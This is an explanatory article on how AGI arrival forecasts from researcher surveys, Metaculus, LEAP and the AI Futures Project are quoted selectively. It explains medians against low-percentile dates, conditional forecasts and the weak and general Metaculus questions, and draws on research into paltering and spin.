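# Selective quotation of forecasts in claims about when AGI will arrive

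## The AGI forecasts that are quoted most, and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about its exact definition and about when it will arrive. Forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, websites that pool predictions, remarks by the heads of AI companies, and models built by small research groups. As of late 2026, the dates in circulation range from 2027 to 2116. Selective quotation means quoting one of these dates accurately while leaving out equally relevant ones that would change the reader's conclusion. To notice it, a reader needs to know who produced a date, what question they were answering, and which point of their forecast the date represents.

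### Where the numbers come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents are researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Two of its questions bear on AGI, though neither uses the term. The all-tasks question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The all-occupations question is about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both concern feasibility, so an occupation counts even if no employer has yet automated it. The forecasts for the two events are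 about 70 years apart, even though the definitions sound similar.

In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The survey's famous "2047" is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, and it may not have been named by any respondent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require the analyst's judgement.

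These figures are also getting old. In July 2025 Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Those results do not seem to have appeared, and writers who cite AI Impacts in late 2026 are still citing opinions from October 2023.

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where users can enter a forecast on a question and revise it whenever they like. The site displays a running combination of everyone's answers. The press quotes two of its questions. The weak question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. The general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and has stricter criteria, including some robotics. Each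 has drawn more than 1,800 forecasters. The combined forecast can move on any day, so a quoted date is nearly impossible to check unless the quotation includes the day it was taken. The general question stood at June 2033 at the end of October 2025 and at 15 April 2030 by the middle of November 2026.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the newest of the regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel every month for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. At the time of the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 members, made up of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Members of the public also answer the surveys, as do superforecasters, who have an accurate record on earlier, mostly geopolitical, questions.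 Most of these superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

Each monthly wave of the survey has its own subject, so the survey does not produce a new AGI date every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave, which dealt with the possible benefits of AI. The date that people quote comes from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and is reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, and that costs no more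 than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people in the field for a report it published in 2025. In its much-quoted result, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result comes from a single survey, and it is about a method and doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

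Nobody surveys the leaders of AI companies. They give dates in interviews, essays and speeches, each with their own idea of what AGI is. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sums up their position as AGI within two to five years. It notes that they have money to raise and a product to promote, but also that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. Their staff make looser forecasts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gives no date or probability but states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

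The recent record gives little reason to discount these forecasts as salesmanship. Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These forecasts covered particular abilities over a short period, so they can't settle who is right about AGI. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that no expert can have a track record at predicting AGI.

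The last group is the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members model the pace of AI research, adjust the results using their own judgement, and publish new dates about once a quarter. They mainly forecast something narrower than AGI, a "superhuman AI researcher". This is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought this was likely to happen in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

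The main reason for the change was that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues ran several calculations based on that estimate. One version of their full model gave a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation from staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

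### One forecast, several dates

Behind most of these dates is a spread of probability over many years. Suppose an imaginary forecaster has 100 percentage points to hand out among the years in which AGI might arrive, and hands them out like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 7% | 29% |
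| 2031 | 6% | 35% |
| 2032 | 5% | 40% |
| 2033 | 4% | 44% |
| 2034 | 3% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% (2% a year) | 70% |
| 2046–2099 | 15% | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 15% | 100% |

The running total passes 10% during 2028, so 2028 is the 10% date. The year with the largest entry is 2029, which makes it the modal (most likely) year, though the forecaster sees only a 10% chance that AGI will arrive that year. The 25% date is 2030. The total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2035, which is the median date, meaning the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The forecaster could therefore truthfully give 2028, 2029, 2030 or 2035 from the same forecast.

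The dates differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines over decades. The mean date is usually later still, because small chances of arrival in distant years raise the average. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, explain such a gap between median and mean in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. If a forecaster allows that AGI may never arrive, as this one does, the mean date cannot be calculated.

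Real forecasts have the same shape. The averaged curve from the all-tasks question reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because it averages many people's curves, the 10% may reflect a minority who expect AGI very soon more than a widespread belief in a one-in-ten chance. Metaculus prints the 25% and 75% dates in brackets after each median. One day in autumn 2026, the general question had a median of 8 November 2030, with March 2028 and October 2036 in brackets. Half of the forecasters' combined probability fell outside that range.

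News reports often quote a forecast date without its probability. The headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), on the government-technology site Nextgov, continues, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The phrase "as soon as" fits a date with a 10% chance of arrival by then as well as one with a 2% chance.

### What counts, and on what condition

Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether a forecast came true. Metaculus lists tests that an AI system must pass. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that a system meets the definition. AI Impacts gave its respondents definitions but, as is usual in surveys, no procedure for deciding whether machines have met them.

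A forecast can't be scored without criteria. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026 for the following twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Benaich normally grades his predictions with some rigour. He marked the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and held that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 prediction?"), observes that the report doesn't define AGI. Readers in late 2027 will therefore be able to disagree about whether the prediction came true even if they have the same evidence.

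A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. If we ask the imaginary forecaster for the median date *assuming AGI arrives before 2100*, the last row of the table drops out and the remaining 85 percentage points become the whole distribution. The median is now 2033, when the running total passes 42.5%, half of 85%. That is two years earlier than before, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional in the same way.

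Other conditions are less mathematical. AI Impacts told respondents to the all-tasks question to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. This condition is important because Lifland and colleagues also call for such a slowdown, so their forecast applies only if their advice isn't followed.

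### The figures in late 2026

The latest available medians are for different events, so they are not early and late answers to the same question. A person could, without contradiction, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, AGI as LEAP describes it in the 2030s, and the automation of every occupation long after that.

Different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is fairly close to LEAP's definition of AGI, apart from LEAP's limit on cost. Yet LEAP's experts, assuming AGI comes before 2100, give it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Some of the gap may reflect the six months between the two forecasts, during which METR published its estimate, but the rest looks like disagreement.

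| Source | Event | Who answered | Date of survey or forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | The AI Futures authors | 10 November 2026 | 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, weak question | First "weakly general" AI system | About 1,800 forecasters | Autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general question | First "general" AI system, on stricter criteria | About 1,900 forecasters | November 2026 | 15 April 2030 |
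| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | The same | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, all-tasks question | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047, if science continues undisrupted |
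| Grace and colleagues, all-occupations question | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 774 published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

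## What makes a quotation selective

Anyone who quotes a single date for AGI has chosen it from dozens, and there is nothing wrong with choosing. Selective quotation is the narrower case in which four things are true:

1. The figure is accurate.
2. Other figures, equally relevant to the reader's question, were available.
3. The writer left them out without notice.
4. A reasonable reader would have concluded something different if the writer had included them.

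The nearest official equivalent is *A new definition*, by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees how UK public bodies use figures. The regulator is concerned when an accurate statement conveys something "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". In its example, interest rates fell from March to April but are still higher than in January. It is correct to say that rates fell from March to April, but "rates are falling" could mislead, and "rates are at an all-time low" is wrong.

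### The four conditions

Suppose the imaginary forecaster, who gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 and a median date of 2035, publishes her whole table, and a newspaper reports that she "sees a chance of AGI by 2028".

The report is accurate. An accurate report has to get both the number and the words around it right. Saying that she "expects AGI by 2028" would have been inaccurate, because she gives an 88% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

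Her median is at least as relevant as her 10% date, since most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know when it is likely. A writer taking ordinary care would also have found it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Misleadingness* (2021) lists warning signs that also apply well to forecasts, including picking data points that the rest of the data don't support, picking one measure when related measures disagree, and putting too much weight on the latest figures.

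A columnist who wants to reassure people could do the same thing in the other direction by writing that this forecaster "thinks AGI probably won't arrive before 2035". That is true, since she puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2034 at 47%, but it leaves out her 29% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

Notice means telling readers that other figures exist and roughly where they lie. A remark that forecasts are uncertain doesn't do this. In *Whose line is it anyway?*, Humpherson similarly complains that stock phrases in official statistics, such as "users should exercise caution", give readers too little help. A warning in the original source isn't enough either. Humpherson describes how the UK Health Security Agency published Covid figures by vaccination status and told readers not to use the raw data to estimate how well vaccines worked. A GB News programme compared the groups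 anyway. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, intervened, and the High Court upheld its right to do so.

The last condition depends on an imagined reader, a device long used in consumer law. In FTC (1983), a policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Sellers aren't responsible for every misreading, so they may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. If a seller addresses a particular group, the commission considers a reasonable member of that group. Regulars on a forecasting site would probably notice that "a chance by 2028" has no probability attached, but a minister reading a briefing might not.

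A quotation is selective only if what it leaves out would change the reader's belief about when AGI will arrive. Changing only their view of what to do about it doesn't count, because two people can agree on a 10% chance by 2028 and disagree about whether that is alarming.

### True statements that mislead

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". It differs from keeping quiet because the palterer offers a fact. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied it in negotiations in *Artful Paltering*. In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a plot of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth most for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When asked about these plans, the buyer either told the truth, lied, or replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

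| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, although groups this small could hide a modest difference.

People are also more willing to mislead with a true statement (paltering) than to lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could either admit this or lie about it. Others could either admit it or say, truthfully, that the car had started in freezing weather the week before. In the second group, 71% chose the misleading truth, while 55% of the first group chose to lie, even though the researchers had made lying more profitable.

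The same paper's survey of 184 executives is also often quoted. In it, 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% reported outright lying. That result needs more caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the paper's data, three of her co-authors reported that she was involved in collecting the executives' answers but not the data for the other studies.

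Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, study a case closer to reporting a forecast than selling land is, and explain why a true statement can mislead. Readers assume that a cooperative speaker tells them as much as they need. Someone who reads one date for AGI will therefore tend to assume that they don't need to know any others. Powell and colleagues tested material from the American Diabetes Association's website, which corrected "myths" about diabetes in ways that were mostly true but badly worded. For example, it assured people with diabetes that they were no more likely than others to catch a cold, and only afterwards mentioned that flu was more dangerous for them.

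The researchers gave 296 people different versions and then a short test. Of those who read the original myths and explanations, 41% correctly answered that diabetes weakens the immune system and makes serious infections more likely, compared with 76% of those who read the same myths with reworded explanations. Powell and colleagues don't think the association meant to mislead anyone.

Medical researchers study a similar problem, which they call "spin". *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) covers 72 treatment trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 42 of them (58%), the abstract's conclusion still stressed a benefit or drew attention away from the main result. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts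 (53%). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports it in 25 of 71 trials (35%).

The most common form of spin in the myeloma trials was optimistic wording, such as calling a failed result "encouraging", which is not selective quotation. But reports of 12 trials emphasized secondary or exploratory results after a disappointing main result, which is very similar to quoting the more convenient of two true dates.

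*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested whether spin changes what readers believe. In the trials, 900 people, mostly patients, read a news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin, and rated the chance that the drug would help patients from 0 to 10. The published versions scored 7.5, 7.6 and 7.2 in the three trials, and the rewritten ones 5.8, 5.8 and 4.9. The rewritten stories also included added cautions, some of them blunt ones about how few early drugs are ever approved, so the gap does not isolate the effect of leaving something out.

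Expertise may weaken the effect without removing it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two on how spin affects readers. One was an experiment with cancer researchers, who rated a treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Together, these experiments make it plausible that an AGI date quoted alone shifts readers' beliefs, but they don't establish by how many years.

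### Faults that look similar

Selective quotation differs from fabrication and honest error in that the quoted number is correct. If a writer invents a survey or mistakes a 10% date for a median, an editor can replace the false statement. A selective quotation is more awkward to correct, because the editor has to add what was left out and the writer can truthfully reply that the number is accurate.

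It is harder to tell a short summary from a selective one. EU consumer law, in a chapter on *Unfair Commercial Practices*, considers the limits of the medium when judging whether an advertiser left out something important. *Advertisements highlighting only part of the total price* (2016), a note by the law firm Eubelius, describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that these limits count only so far as it was impossible to include all the important information. That test seems too strict for journalism, but it is right to consider whether there was room for what was left out. There is usually room to give more than one date from a forecast, since "10% by 2028, 50% by 2035" is only six words long. When there is room for only one date, "even odds by 2035" at least shows the reader that AGI could arrive earlier or later.

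People can also disagree about which forecast is best without quoting selectively. Someone may trust superforecasters more than AI researchers, or think an early date should be the headline figure because preparation takes years. If they give their reasons and acknowledge the other figures, they are making an argument, and critics should answer it as one. The Office for Statistics Regulation similarly accepts that people in politics may draw very different conclusions from the same statistics.

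### Hard cases

Suppose a reporter copies "a chance of AGI by 2028" from another newspaper without having seen the forecaster's table. The quotation is selective if the table is public and a quick check would have turned it up. The reporter was careless rather than dishonest, but readers end up with the same mistaken belief either way. If the forecaster had published only the date by which she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving, the quotation would not be selective, because there would have been no other figure to leave out.

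A headline can be selective and misleading even when the article below it gives every date correctly. Many people read only the headline, so it makes sense to judge it separately from the article. The FTC similarly warns that accurate text in an advertisement may not make up for a false headline. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so the fault may lie with an editor. Sources can also help prevent misleading headlines. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) advises public bodies to ask which single sentence a journalist would quote and to make sure it wouldn't mislead on its own.

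Suppose a campaigner writes in a leaflet, "We lead with her 10% date, 2028, because governments need time to prepare. Her median is 2035." This is not selective quotation, even if the leaflet is alarming, because readers have both figures and the reason for the emphasis. The case is less clear if the campaigner writes only that 2028 is "at the early end". Readers then know that other dates are later, but not how much later. That is probably adequate notice when the gap is small and inadequate when it is large. A newspaper that repeats 2028 from the leaflet without the explanation has quoted selectively, even though the campaigner did not.

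### Doesn't every summary select?

There is a serious objection to all this, and it runs as follows:

1. Any account of AGI forecasts that is shorter than the forecasts themselves leaves figures out.
2. No neutral rule determines which figures to keep. The median is a choice, and so are the survey, the question and the group of experts.
3. Different choices leave readers with different beliefs.
4. So every summary is selective, and a charge that applies to everyone tells us nothing about anyone.

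On this view, people who complain of selective quotation are only complaining that somebody chose a figure they would not have chosen.

The first two premises are true and the third is often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The charge is that the writer selected without notice and that this changed what a reasonable reader would believe. Many summaries give notice and don't mislead. A summary that gives a median and a range leaves out most of the distribution, but a reader who then saw the full table would find little in it surprising. The FTC makes the same distinction when it states that "not all omissions are deceptive", even where the missing information would have been useful.

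One weakness of this answer is that people who disagree about AGI will also disagree about which forecasts are equally relevant. Someone who thinks that AI company staff know most will not accept that a survey of academics is equally relevant, so the second condition is open to the same objection. Relying on a reasonable reader is also a problem, because critics rarely test what readers concluded and tend to imagine a reader who reacts as they would. It is also unclear how different the conclusion has to be. Learning that the median forecast is 2035 rather than 2028 would change most people's view of when AGI will arrive, but a change from 2035 to 2037 would barely affect it.

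Selective quotation is easiest to show when the missing figure comes from the same source as the quoted one. If a forecaster publishes a 10% date and a median side by side, it is hard to argue that the median was irrelevant or impossible to find. The charge is hardest to support when a writer has quoted one survey and ignored another, because the critic must also show that the ignored survey was as good. Otherwise the complaint is little more than a difference of opinion.

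### Why intent is not required

None of the four conditions depends on the writer's intent. Selective quotation therefore differs from paltering, which *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* treats as deliberate by definition. It is closer to spin, which Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, define as intentional or unintentional.

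The main reason is that readers come away with the same belief whatever the motive, as the diabetes website illustrates. There is also a practical reason: philosophers and other regulators consulted by the Office for Statistics Regulation agreed that deciding whether someone meant to mislead is difficult, subjective and likely to start a needless argument. Even a candid confession may not settle the question, since Rogers and colleagues found that people who mislead others with true statements judge their own conduct more kindly than the people they mislead do.

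One drawback of defining selective quotation without requiring intent is that the phrase sounds like an accusation of dishonesty. A critic who uses it about a careless reporter may be unfair to them without meaning to be.

There is rarely proof of intent in the documented cases about AGI forecasts, because the evidence is mostly published texts. Anyone can compare an article with the survey it quotes and see which figures are missing, but not whether the writer read the whole survey, copied the number from a press release or lost a sentence to an editor. Emails or drafts could show this, but outsiders seldom see them. The best public clue would be that a writer repeated the lone figure after someone had pointed out the others, though even that could be stubbornness about which forecast deserves attention.

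## Choosing the question: weak, general and undefined AGI

The titles of Metaculus's weak and general questions differ by one word, but over the past year or so their medians have been roughly three to six years apart. A writer may quote the weak question because they want an early date for AGI, or because they haven't noticed that there are two questions.

### What each question requires

Each question describes a single AI system that passes four tests. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the weak question's tests. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a copy of the general question as Metaculus once worded it.

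| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, meant for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person | Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Do well on the Winograd challenge, a set of language-comprehension problems | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam-style questions |
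| Maths or programming | Score about 600 on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment |

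The biggest addition in the general question is the model car, which tests the requirement for "general robotic capabilities". The weak question doesn't require a machine to handle objects. The conversation is also harder in the general question, because the judges are instructed to ask questions that favour the human participants and expose the computer.

The general question is fairly lenient in other respects. The conversation and the car each require only one successful demonstration. The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system meets the criteria, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does. The date that counts is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities.

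Both questions also require a unified system. A company could not meet the criteria by putting a game-playing program, a chatbot and a robot controller behind one interface. Under the general question, for example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it assembles the car.

The gap between the two medians changes because both forecasts move. Both medians appear together on four occasions: on a page for Anthony's weak question, in a copy that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved, and in two later Metaculus listings.

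| Date | Weak question | General question | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | About 5 years 8 months | Anthony |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | About 4 years 4 months | Longterm Wiki |
| About June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | About 4 years 8 months | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 3 years 2 months | Metaculus |

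A fair comparison of the two questions needs medians from the same day. The weak AGI median from March 2026 is only two years earlier than the general AGI median of 15 April 2030 that Metaculus showed in November, mostly because the general forecast had moved in the meantime.

### Calling the weak question "AGI"

Suppose a newspaper had written in autumn 2026, "Metaculus forecasters expect AGI in September 2027." That date is correct for the weak question, but the site listed the general question directly below it, with a date three years later. A reader who saw both would probably conclude that AGI was further off, or at least ask how the questions differed. An article that mentioned neither the general question nor the word "weakly" would be hard to defend.

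The newspaper's best defence would be that Metaculus also calls the weak version AGI. A related question on the site asks how many months will pass between "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and an earlier wording of the weak question defined its subject as "an artificial general intelligence". Since the term has no official definition, the newspaper's sentence is not plainly false, so the fault narrowly qualifies as selective quotation. If the newspaper had attributed the September 2027 date to the general question, it would have made an ordinary mistake.

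It is reasonable to call a system that passes the weak question's tests general in some sense. The tests sample unrelated abilities, and a single system that managed all of them could presumably do much else. But passing them wouldn't show that the system could do most cognitive work. A good SAT score and skill at an old video game are weak evidence that a system could run a legal case or manage a building project, since AI systems have often been much better at some things than at others that people find easier.

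*Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* reports the weak question's date, then 2036, as the forecast for the "first AGI". The label is harmless here because the post also lists the four tests and warns that passing them is easier than being "fully human level intelligent", so readers can judge the date for themselves.

The details of the weak question can matter more than a reader would guess. When a user opened Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median on the weak question was 18 October 2025. The question was still open a year after that date. One trader had bet against the event because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The limit on SAT papers may also be an obstacle, since it would be hard to show that a model trained on a large part of the internet had seen fewer than ten of them. Newspaper readers who ask when AGI will arrive don't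 have these requirements in mind. For them, a date from the weak question can therefore be too early if the modest tests decide it, or too late if the awkward ones do.

### A wiki that swapped the questions

Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*, last edited at the end of January 2026, has a table of Metaculus medians by year. It lists a median of about 2030 for 2025 and "Nov 2027" for 2026, and records the change as a fall of three years. The page's opening description also gives November 2027 as the Metaculus median, directly after a sentence about the chance of AGI.

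The November 2027 date almost certainly belongs to the weak question. Further down the page, another table lists both questions:

| Question, as the wiki labels it | Median | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| "First General AI Announced" | 30 November 2027 | 1,700+ |
| "Weakly General AI" | November 2033 | 1,800+ |

On these figures, forecasters would expect a system that meets the stricter criteria six years before one that meets the weaker criteria. That is possible, because the general question doesn't include the video game, but it would be very odd. Three months earlier, the page for Anthony's question had shown the reverse, with the weak question at October 2027 and 1,700 forecasters, and the general question at June 2033 and 1,800. The copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March also gives the weak question the earlier date. Whoever compiled the table seems to have swapped the two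 questions' figures.

The swap reverses the trend. Longterm Wiki's entry for 2025 fits the general question, whose median on Metaculus was 4 April 2030 early that year. The same question would have given November 2033 for the 2026 entry. Its median had therefore moved about three and a half years later, while the wiki shows the forecast moving three years earlier. 80,000 Hours also found in February 2026 that the general question's median had moved later over the previous year, though by two years. The size of the change depends on which days one compares.

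The wiki page makes a smaller error of the same kind when it describes July 2026 to February 2031 as an 80% range around the November 2027 median. Metaculus normally shows the 25% and 75% dates, so this was probably a 50% range, which would mean the forecasters were less certain than the page suggests.

This was a mistake rather than selective quotation, because the wiki page attached a date to the wrong question but also included the other date. The page gives two more dates elsewhere. In one place Metaculus forecasts "aggregate to approximately 2040-2045", and in another the date is mid-2030, with a note about a stricter definition that requires robotics. A reader of the whole page would see that something was wrong, but someone who read only the description at the top would come away with November 2027, just as they would if a writer had deliberately presented the weak question as AGI.

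### "Better than humans at all relevant tasks"

A writer can also take a date from Metaculus and describe the event in stronger terms than the question does. In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead (2022) assesses how much climate change threatens the long-term future. He argues in the summary that advanced AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war are more pressing problems for anyone deciding where to put extra time or money. To support this, he writes that Metaculus forecasters expect AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042.

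A reader asked Halstead online how he got this from the question's criteria. Halstead replied that he thought this was what AGI meant. He agreed that it wasn't explicit in the criteria but had thought it was implied, and he asked whether he should change the report. The reader answered that it depended on how much forecasters go by the exact criteria rather than the general feel of the question. The reader expected the criteria to matter quite a lot and preferred a more careful sentence, because "AGI" brings to mind things that the criteria don't cover. The original sentence was still in the summary in 2026.

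The reader was right that neither question requires a system to be better than humans at all relevant tasks. The general question describes its tests as things that at least some people can already do, and a machine only has to seem human to pass a Turing test. If the forecasters answered the question as written, their date for AI that surpasses people at everything would presumably have been later than 2042.

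The all-tasks question in the AI Impacts survey is much closer to Halstead's wording. Its median forecast in 2022 was about 2060, based on 80,000 Hours' report that the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the following year's survey. The 18-year difference from the Metaculus forecast can't all be due to the definition, because the survey's respondents were AI researchers, while anyone who signs up can forecast on Metaculus. But the survey would have been more useful to a reader who wanted to know when AI would be better than people at every task.

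Halstead's sentence was easier to challenge because he had tried to explain what AGI meant. If he had written only that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in 2042, readers would have known less, and there would have been no description to compare with the criteria.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

The exchange raises a possible defence of both Halstead and people who label the weak question "AGI". Perhaps few forecasters study the criteria. They may see a headline about general AI and enter the date by which they expect AI to be able to do most of what people do. If so, a writer who says the forecast is about AGI in the ordinary sense is describing what the forecasters meant.

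There is some evidence for this in the "key factors" that Metaculus users can attach to a question, which are developments they think would move the date. In November 2026, the factors Metaculus displayed for the general question included funding for AI companies, US regulation, a war over Taiwan and AI that copes with unfamiliar situations, but not model cars or exam scores. These lists are a poor guide to how people forecast, though. In 2025, a list for the weak question showed 22 votes for the effect of AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

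Forecasters on Metaculus do, however, have a reason to read the written criteria closely, since they know the criteria will decide whether they were right. The trader on another site who bet against weak AGI because of *Montezuma's Revenge* was clearly reading closely. The incentive is weaker than for a question about next month's inflation figures, because the AGI questions may stay open for years, and in principle until 2200. The gap between the two medians also shows that forecasters distinguish between the questions, but they might be responding to the robotics test or only to the word "weakly".

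Some forecasters probably follow the criteria, others the headline, and many a bit of both. The median therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions. Treating it as a forecast of human-level AI requires a separate argument that the criteria closely match the ordinary meaning of AGI, as Halstead's reader pointed out.

This defence helps a newspaper even less if it reports a forecast for the weak question as a forecast for AGI. Forecasters who went by the headline will have read the words "weakly general", so they were forecasting something less than AGI, as were those who went by the detailed criteria.

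### Why the general question is not a neutral standard

Always quoting the general question would not avoid these problems. 80,000 Hours criticizes its definition as both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI. A system might be able to do remote office jobs or help with scientific research years before one can build the car. The definition is also too lax because none of its four tests involves a long project or a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

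These criticisms are compatible because a system has to pass every test, so the general question resolves only when AI passes the hardest one. Its date could therefore mislead in either direction, and nobody knows yet which error is more likely. If robotics is the last test AI passes, the question may resolve after AI has already transformed office work, and its date will make AGI look further away than it is for most purposes. If robotics turns out to be easy, the question may resolve while AI still can't be trusted to do a month's work unsupervised, and its date will make AGI look too close.

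In June 2026, a writer who wanted to reassure office workers could have quoted the general question's median of February 2033 as the date of AGI without mentioning that the criteria include robotics. That would have been selective in the same way as quoting the weak question to alarm people, because office jobs don't require physical assembly.

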